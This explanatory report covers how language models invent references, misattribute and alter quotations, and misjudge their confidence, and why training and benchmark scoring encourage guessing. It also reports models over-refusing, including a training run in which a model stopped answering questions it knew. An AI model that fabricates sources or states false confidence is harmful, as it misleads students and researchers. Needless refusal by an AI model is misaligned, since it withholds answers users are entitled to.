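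Both audits found that invented references rose most sharply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. To explain the lag, Topaz's team points to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. However, the rise came at about the same time on preprint servers, which have no such delay. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that newer AI search and research assistants encouraged authors to delegate their citations, which is plausible but untested.

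The evidence suggests that language models caused most of the increase, though it can't show where any particular reference came from. The low rates in published papers are consistent with the high rates in tests, since authors still find most references themselves. If models invent a fifth of the references they suggest, unchecked suggestions would need to account for only about 2% of arXiv's references to produce the 0.39% rate found there.

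### Fields and authors most affected

In August 2025, an estimated 1.91% of references on SSRN were invented, compared with 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. The social sciences and computer science had the highest rates of any field. In the biomedical audit, the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. In one 2025 review of surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist.

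Papers by single authors and small teams had more invented references than those by large teams. On papers with invented references, the last author listed, often the senior researcher, also tended to be less experienced, with 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central than last authors on similar papers. By 2025, they were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that language models helped these authors catch up, but the data can't rule out other reasons, such as new researchers publishing more as their careers develop.

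A journal's standing offers limited protection against invented references. Rates were lowest in the most-cited tenth of biomedical journals and highest in the least-cited tenth, with no clear trend in between.

Invented references also distort credit. The author names on them were 22% less likely to match a known researcher than the names on real references. The researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications than those named on comparable real references, and were slightly more likely to have male names. Models apparently tend to use prominent researchers' names when they invent references.

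### What arXiv and journals do

In 2026, arXiv said it may ban authors for one year if there is incontrovertible evidence that they failed to check a model's output. Tay reports that examples of such evidence include invented references and placeholder data left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's paper only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced this on social media rather than on a formal policy page.

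arXiv's ordinary screening was not designed to check references. Moderators open the PDF if something in the title or abstract looks suspicious, and they look more closely at papers that software has flagged, for example because of an unusual bibliography. By August 2025, rejected manuscripts had a much higher share of invented references (2.2%) than accepted ones, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 79% of all invented references still got through.

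Conferences have responded more strictly. ACL (2026), a leading conference on computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after experts confirmed that the papers cited works that did not exist. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references for another conference, ICLR 2026, and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checks. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference.

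Journals vary more in how they handle invented references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and doesn't let their authors resubmit. Several publishers now use or are developing automated checks, but people still have to check the results. In the Nature analysis, 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications had genuine references.

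Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, says that its software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which would mean that journals stop most of them. Yet when Zhao, Wang and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, they estimated that 85% of the invented references survived. Both can be true if journals stop invented references mainly by rejecting whole manuscripts and seldom correct the reference lists of papers they accept. (Shockman also has a product to sell.)

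Journals rarely correct papers after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, and that journals have acted on about 45. Google Scholar can also create an entry for a work just because other papers cite it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024. A student who looks up an invented reference may therefore find it listed, and needs to open the work itself to be sure that it exists.

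## Misattributed and altered quotations

A reader who opens a cited work can also check any quotation from it. A model can credit a real quotation to the wrong person or work, change its wording, or invent a quotation.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's study of chatbots' answers about the news, found quotations that were misattributed, altered or untraceable. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a deal over Ukraine's minerals "balanced and fair", although the source it cited attributed the words to the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions", but the phrase in the BBC article it cited was "savage pay cuts". The same answer included a statement from the city council that the study's journalists couldn't find anywhere.

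Replacing "savage" with "drastic" hardly affects the meaning, but a student writing about the union's rhetoric would be analysing a word its leader didn't use.

### The wrong author

People credited stray lines to famous names long before chatbots existed. Voltaire usually gets the credit for "I will defend to the death your right to say it", but the line comes from Evelyn Beatrice Hall's *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906), where it sums up Voltaire's attitude. A model trained on the web will have seen the line next to Voltaire's name far more often than next to Hall's. (It may still get this one right, because so many articles discuss the mistake.)

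If a model can't identify the source of a quotation, it can only infer the author from the topic and style. A famous author's name appears near that topic more often in the training text than a lesser-known author's, so the model is more likely to produce the famous name.

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models two sets of nearly 8,000 popular quotations, each 5 to 30 words long, and asked who wrote them. The models had no search tool, and reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 27% of one set and 23% of the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. At least six of the other models stayed below 10%. Answers that named no one also counted as failures, so these figures don't show how often a model gave a wrong name.

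All the models did better on more famous authors. That fits the explanation above, but it could also mean that models know more about famous people. Checking whether the wrong names were more famous than the right ones would be a more direct test. Berman and colleagues dropped every quotation that their source listed under more than one author, which probably removed many of the lines that people most often misattribute.

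The two best models were also about 10 points more accurate for white men than for white women, Black men or Black women, even though the researchers had matched the groups for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each author's name.

A model may also omit the author of a quotation even when it can identify them. When the prompt asked only for the context in which a quotation was written, GPT-5.1 gave the right author for 13% of the first set, about half as many as when asked directly for the author. In another version, the prompt included the author, and GPT-5.1 still failed to name them about 4% of the time.

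*What Makes an Ideal Quote* (2026) likewise found GPT-4o weak at identifying an author or source from the quotation alone.

A search tool should make the task much easier. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took excerpts from ten news articles from each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

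The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

| Tool | Result on 200 excerpts |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% answered incorrectly |
| DeepSeek | wrong source for 115 (58%) |
| ChatGPT | 134 articles identified incorrectly (67%) |
| Grok 3 | 94% answered incorrectly |
| Gemini | completely correct once |
| Copilot | declined more often than it answered |

An answer that named the right article but gave a wrong link counted as partially incorrect, so the 94% for Grok 3 is not the share of answers that named the wrong article. 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages. For someone who only wants to know where a passage came from, a broken link is a smaller problem than the wrong newspaper.

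ChatGPT signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to respond, so at least 119 of its 134 errors came without warning. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

Some of the failures are understandable because some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, but the tools could still have indicated when they couldn't open an article. The researchers ran each query only once, and the tools they tested are now almost two years old.

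### Altered and invented wording

Models recall the gist of a text more easily than its exact wording. Training adjusts a model's parameters instead of storing a copy of each text. Paraphrases help the model learn an idea, but only verbatim copies help it learn the wording. A model can probably recite a famous speech from *Hamlet* because many pages reproduce it, but a sentence from a monograph may appear in the training text once or not at all.

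Popular misquotations make altered quotations more likely. Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power "tends to corrupt", which people often shorten to "power corrupts", turning a tendency into a rule. A model's training data will contain both versions.

A quotation also has to be right in every word. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 21-word sentence correctly about 81% of the time ($0.99^{21}\approx 0.81$) and a 50-word passage about 61% of the time. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that next-word training favours fluency over accuracy. A wrong word will therefore usually fit the sentence, and a reader has no reason to notice the change.

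Supplying the source should help a great deal, but the model still writes the quotation one token at a time and can alter it. In December 2024 the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news, with instructions to use its articles. After the singer Liam Payne died, his family said in a statement that he would "forever live" in their hearts. Perplexity changed this to "live forever", added "always" later in the sentence, and replaced "funny" with "loving".

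Eight quotations in the BBC's test were either altered or missing from the cited article. None came from ChatGPT. The BBC's summary, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), reports that 13% of quotations had such a fault, but that figure is eight quotations divided by the 62 answers that contained any. If those answers had two quotations each on average, the rate per quotation would be about 6%. The figure is rough because there were only eight cases.

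In the EBU's larger study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers that the free versions of the same four assistants gave in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Copilot also quoted least often.

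This 12% is a share of answers and includes only problems that the journalists considered significant. The BBC's earlier test counted individual quotations, so comparing the two results can't show whether quotations had become more accurate.

Some alterations changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". In Perplexity's version, the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a judgment that Turkey has not met them.

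ChatGPT seems to have turned a paraphrase into a quotation when it quoted Justin Trudeau, Canada's former prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada, he had called them "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets then reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war.

Missing quotation marks are also a problem for students. The US broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity had left out the quotation marks that would separate a source's words from a paraphrase. A student who copied such a passage could plagiarize without knowing it.

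The figures from the Tow Center, the BBC and the EBU all concern news, so they don't measure how often a model misquotes Kant or a medieval charter. The test by Berman and colleagues doesn't either, because it used popular lines and asked only who wrote them. The classics may well be easier to quote accurately than news, since their exact words appear on many websites, while a recent monograph that few people quote is probably harder. None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026, so current error rates could be much lower.

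### *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality. He had used ChatGPT and Claude while working on it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1504*. Within a week Benjamin Mullin, a reporter for The New York Times, asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The newspaper then reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it had reviewed.

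One quotation in the book has the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing an advanced language model to a mirror. FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reports that Swisher told The New York Times she "never said that". Another person quoted in the book told The New York Times (2026) that the phrase might fairly describe their work, but that as far as they knew they had never used it. Both quotations were believable because they suited their supposed speakers.

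Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports 26 faulty quotations in the book, which has more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing with over 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that some AI errors were easy to catch, such as dead links, false DOIs and quotations with no source, but some that read smoothly remained in the book.

Rosenbaum also suggests that AI tools "fixed" some quotations during editing. That is a believable explanation for altered wording, and a good reason to recheck every quotation after a chatbot has polished a draft. It explains the Swisher quotation less well, because by her account there was no original to alter.

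The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a source, according to a summary listed alongside Feedbagel's *Book About AI and Truth Contains AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes, Author Admits*.

Swisher could deny the quotation when the reporter asked. Nobody can ask Voltaire, so a student has to rely on the texts.

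### Checking a quotation

The quickest check is to search the web, a book database or the PDF for six to eight consecutive words in quotation marks. If that finds nothing, another part of the sentence may work, because the model may have changed only one word. A search for "drastic pay reductions" would miss the BBC's article on the Birmingham strike, but a search for the union leader's name and "£8,000", which appears in both versions, would probably find it.

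A search can miss a quotation even when it is genuine, because the book isn't online or the website uses a different translation. It can also turn up the quotation under the wrong name, as with the thousands of pages that credit Voltaire with Hall's line. Pages that repeat a quotation without a source are very weak evidence, however many there are.

The next step is to find the page in the edition cited. Page numbers differ between editions, so a correct reference can look false to someone using a different one. Scholars cite some authors by numbers that stay the same across editions and translations, such as the Stephanus numbers for Plato. With a translated work, the translator matters too. A model may blend two published translations or produce its own, so the student would be quoting an English sentence that no translator wrote, even though the idea is in the original.

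Finally, the surrounding passage shows whose view the words express. In the BBC's test, Perplexity attributed the phrase "passive, slow and disjointed", about the early response to the pandemic in Wales, to the report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, but it came from a lawyer for bereaved families. In Hall's book, the words "was his attitude now" follow the famous line and show that she is summarising. The same check matters in philosophy, where writers often set out an objection at length before rejecting it. The speakers in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* disagree with one another, so an accurately quoted sentence may not be Hume's opinion.

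## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model that doesn't know who said a quotation could say so, but models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons. Pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if its training text contains none. The tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing, which makes it harder for post-training to remove the errors.

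### Why pretraining produces errors

The first part of the explanation compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that produces only valid statements must give them higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone who can read those probabilities can use them to judge whether a statement is valid. A model that judges some kind of fact badly must therefore also make errors when it writes about such facts.

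A model can avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting error-free training text. But neither approach achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the overall distribution of the text, including sentences the model hasn't seen.

For the formal version, let $V$ be the set of plausible valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The judging task mixes the two equally. Half of its statements come from the training distribution, and half are random picks from $E$. The judge accepts a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

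$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model produces is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.5%. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training text that it would accept.

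The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Every false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of $E$ that it accepts is therefore no larger than the model's probability of producing one of those statements.
2. The share of the training text that the judge rejects is at most $\delta$ more than the share of the model's own output that it rejects.
3. That rejected output consists of false statements and valid ones. Each valid one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they contribute at most $|V|/|E|$.
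4. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$. Each kind comes from one half of the judging task, so the sum is also twice $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$. Rearranging gives the inequality.

If the judge got 10% of birthday statements wrong and $\delta$ were 1%, at least 18.5% of the model's own birthday statements would be false.

The result matters only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by some factor would fit the text better, further training would make that change. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but reinforcement learning can make it worse.

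### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues link the error rate on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, to the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many never appear. A model can in principle memorise a fact that appears once, but it can only guess one that never appears.

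With $s$ for the singleton rate, $N$ for the number of training examples and $|E|$ now for the number of wrong answers to each question, the result is that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta .$$

Suppose the training text contains 100 million sentences that each state someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then $s$ is 20%. Subtracting the second term (about 0.5%) and the third (about 1.5%) shows that a well-calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million sentences and the same singleton rate, the third term would be nearly 12%, and the minimum would drop to about 8%. The shorthand that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections.

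The error rate applies when questions ask about people as often as the training text discusses them, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than a village doctor's. A student who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors than the singleton rate suggests.

Dissertation titles fit the theorem less well. The theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that each fact has only one wording, but a title depends partly on its author's field. Knowing the field helps a model produce a believable title but hardly helps it produce the exact one. Models seldom get Einstein's dissertation title wrong, because so many texts mention it.

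Missing facts are only one source of error. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models often failed to recall facts they had stored, and these failures add to the theorem's minimum error. A model may also be badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. Real training text also contains errors, which lead to further mistakes.

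### Why post-training doesn't remove the guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of marking tests rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q$, and declining scores zero. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore has a higher expected score than declining.

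On any test that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a model that always guesses will rank higher than one that has the same knowledge but declines when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for declining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

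Adding more tests of hallucination wouldn't solve this, they argue, because a model that does well on one would still score lower on all the other benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the effect is stronger when developers also train the model on a benchmark's questions, because the reward then acts on the model directly.

Human ratings also encourage guessing. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not change this preference.

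The argument about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues prove only that guessing maximises the score, not that leaderboards caused any particular model to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes without separating the two experimentally. The 2026 study is designed to compare questions about obscure real works with unanswerable ones, so that the model knows about equally little in both cases but the honest reply differs. HalluHard made a similar comparison between obscure and invented works, though not to test incentives.

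### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points.

The size of the penalty follows from the threshold. If the chance of being right is $q$ and the penalty is $k$, answering has an expected score of $q-(1-q)k$. For a model to break even at exactly $q=t$, this must be zero there, so

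$$t-(1-t)k=0,\qquad k=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With this penalty the expected score of an answer is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
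|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary marking, and the second is the net score used in AA-Omniscience. Exams for people have used similar rules, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

Stating the confidence threshold matters because people need different levels of caution. When models aren't told the penalty for wrong answers, a higher penalty favors the more cautious model, as with the Gemini and Claude models on AA-Omniscience. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Testers could check for this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

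### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Several mathematical results seem to rule out a model that never hallucinates. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result about facts seen once, which did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. Their conclusion depends on the model being calibrated in the sense that pretraining encourages.

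A 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues shows that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains, the proof treats the truth as a function that a computer could calculate and a hallucination as any mismatch between that function and the model's output. No language model can match every such function on every input. This result doesn't depend on training data or calibration, but the failures could be rare or occur only on questions that nobody asks.

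Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is unavoidable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. In a summary for OpenAI, they agree that no model will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but they argue that a model doesn't have to give false answers to those questions.

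The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a failure. If the true answer is "1879", then "I don't know" is a mismatch under Xu's definition but an abstention under the definition used for most question-and-answer tests. A student can tolerate an abstention much more easily than a false date.

However, the database program is safe because it can do so little. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work that shows a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid output. The practical question is therefore how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

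### Stating the penalty to a model

Kalai and colleagues have since tried an equivalent version of their rule on four leading models, giving $t$ points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the four models declined more often as the threshold $t$ rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

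Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from four model families at three stages of post-training each. The models answered short factual questions under various instructions, and small changes in wording had very large effects. The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 questions, with the threshold at 0.75 except in the row without a threshold.

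| Instruction | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| The scoring rule alone | 20% |
| The rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| The rule in two other wordings | 35% and 10% |
| The rule and a request to be brief | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule and a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of the questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent unless its estimate of being right changed.

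The model already declined 93% of questions at 0.5, so there was little room for an increase. But Moon also tested four other models whose abstention rates with the line were between 38% and 66%, and those rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they did not have to estimate this themselves. A model that followed the rule would give an answer with a stated 70% chance of being right at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. The result is less clear for two of the four model families, because their own assessment of the answer influenced their decisions about as much as the stated chance did.

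Moon reviews other experiments with similar results. In one, called RiskEval, abstention hardly changed with the penalty. In another, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, where it should have answered almost anything. On Kim and Jung's mathematics questions, too, permission to abstain had a large effect, while the size of the penalty had almost none. A high abstention rate on a test that states a penalty is therefore poor evidence that a model abstains based on how likely it is to be right.

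### The cost of refusing too much

A more cautious model also declines questions it would have answered correctly. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, although it got 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer. Declining them all is still the better choice if the model had the same 32% chance on each, since that is below the threshold. But a model that could tell which ones it knew would do far better by answering those.

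Moon tested this by having a program, rather than the model, decide which answers to show. The program made the model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether each answer was correct and read the probability the model gave to "correct". It adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, and showed an answer only if its adjusted probability was above the threshold.

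At a threshold of 0.5, this program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The same models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% and got 82% of those right. The program scored about 13 points more per 100 questions because it gave many more correct answers. The models therefore had information about which answers were right that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

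The advantage depended on adjusting the probabilities with questions similar to those the program would later face. When Moon adjusted them on TriviaQA's quiz questions and applied the result to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program was overconfident. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than it would have by declining every question. A university that tuned such a filter on introductory questions could find it similarly overconfident on specialist ones.

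### Training with the penalty

Telling a trained model about a penalty differs from training it with one, and Kalai and colleagues hope that new scoring rules will change what developers train for. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show how training with a penalty can go wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on easy and hard questions, penalizing wrong answers and giving a score of zero for declining to answer.

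Within ten training steps, the model almost stopped answering questions, including 500 separate ones it could answer. Its median probability of answering those 500 fell from 100% to below 1%. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge.

The mixture of questions was hard enough that answering all of them lost points on average. The model could improve its score most quickly by declining more questions in general, including easy ones. Once it almost never answered, it almost never earned a point for a right answer, so nothing in the training pushed it back towards answering. Developers usually add a term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that its pull fades at the same rate as the reward.

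Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement. In a control run without a reward signal on the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

Che and colleagues chose the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how often collapse happens in practice. A larger version, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Two other training methods, TruthRL and TIAR, have reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest this is because those methods used a penalty of only one point and probably easier training questions.

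One proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, $c$, from 0 to 1. The model earns $1-(Y-c)^2$ points, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gets the highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Whoever runs the model can then set a confidence threshold and withhold answers below it.

Training that rewards only accurate confidence creates another problem, because a model can score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Reporting 0% confidence in such an answer earns the full 1 point, while reporting 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an expected 0.79. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which training with this score reduced accuracy from 9% to zero, while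 calibration looked almost perfect.

Che and colleagues therefore add a larger reward for correct answers. In the small model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they measured the model's confidence from its internal state and did not test its written statements of confidence.

### Errors made with confidence

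A confidence threshold does not prevent a false answer when the model's confidence in it is above the threshold. If a model assigns a common misconception a 95% chance of being true, answering is still the best choice under the rule, even at $t=0.9$. The rule penalizes such errors heavily, but avoiding them requires better knowledge or better calibration.

Readers can rarely tell from an answer's wording whether it is wrong. In Sadi and colleagues' test of vague questions, someone using hedging to tell a random right answer from a random wrong one would succeed 56% of the time, barely better than chance. When a question was missing a detail, only 6% of answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

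### Confidence before and after a task

How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy depends partly on how that confidence is measured. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes between the confidence researchers can infer from a model's probabilities and the confidence the model states in words, which is the only kind most users see. Earlier research found that the probabilities predict correctness fairly well, at least in larger models on multiple-choice questions.

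*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of chatbots and people. In one of its five studies, 164 people tried to identify 20 rough sketches in a drawing game. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played it 30 times. Both the people and the chatbots predicted their scores beforehand and estimated them afterwards, without seeing the right answers.

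| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

ChatGPT predicted its score on a sketch-recognition task about as well as people did on average, but its estimate got worse after it had done the task, while people's estimates got slightly better. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then estimated that it had recognised 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from struggling with a sketch, while the chatbots had no comparable signal.

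The chatbots' stated confidence still partly distinguished right guesses from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong guess, ChatGPT had stated higher confidence in the right one about 76% of the time, close to the 79% for people, even though it greatly overestimated how many of its answers were right. An outside program can correct that kind of error, as Moon's did, using only the ranking of answers by confidence and some questions with known answers.

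Recognising sketches is very different from answering academic questions, and both models date from 2024. In the same series of studies, ChatGPT-3.5 was well calibrated when predicting American football results, with an estimated accuracy of 67% and an actual accuracy of 66%.

Other evidence supports the finding that a model's confidence is less reliable once it has given an answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reduced overconfidence on MMLU and GPQA by asking only for the model's confidence in one prompt and for its answer in another. Che and colleagues cite research in which stated confidence matched a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. A student may therefore get a more reliable response by asking about confidence in a new conversation than by asking "Are you sure?" below an answer.

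Across the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested, the models that most often declined to answer questions beyond their knowledge did not reliably have the most accurate stated confidence. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate link between the two.

### Training models to reason

Reasoning can help a model use information it already has. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, correctly counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK by spelling the word out. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

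Reasoning training may also make a model less willing to decline. Developers often train reasoning on mathematics problems with known answers and reward only the right number. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that the model then learns to always give an answer, even to questions it should decline. It cites a study in which training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, led to hallucinations in the use of software tools.

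But reasoning doesn't affect every model the same way. On HalluHard's short questions, it made the DeepSeek models decline less often and GPT-5.2 decline more often. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini both reason before answering, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined questions on SimpleQA. That difference more likely comes from what OpenAI rewarded in training than from reasoning itself.

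## Whether students and experts notice the errors

A false answer does less harm if the reader notices the error. Researchers have tested how often this happens by showing people model answers that contain errors and counting how many errors they catch.

### A graded exercise in econometrics

In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (2025), Dang and Nguyen used an assignment to test 211 second-year students at King's Business School in London. The students were taking a compulsory course in econometrics, the statistical methods that economists use. In one sub-question, worth 15% of the mark, they assessed an answer from ChatGPT 3.5. They were told to judge the econometrics and ignore the style, according to Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*

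Only 20% of the students, or about 42, found the error. This was graded coursework, so they could take their time. Students with strong grades, good writing and good interpretive skills did better, as did those who were sceptical of AI. Skill at applying what they had memorised helped less, perhaps because a student can use a formula correctly without being able to tell when someone else has misused it.

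The 20% comes from one answer in one subject, and a more obvious mistake would have produced a higher figure. Everyone received solutions and feedback after the assignment, and students who had missed the error did as well in the final exam as those who had found it. That is encouraging, but there was no group without feedback for comparison.

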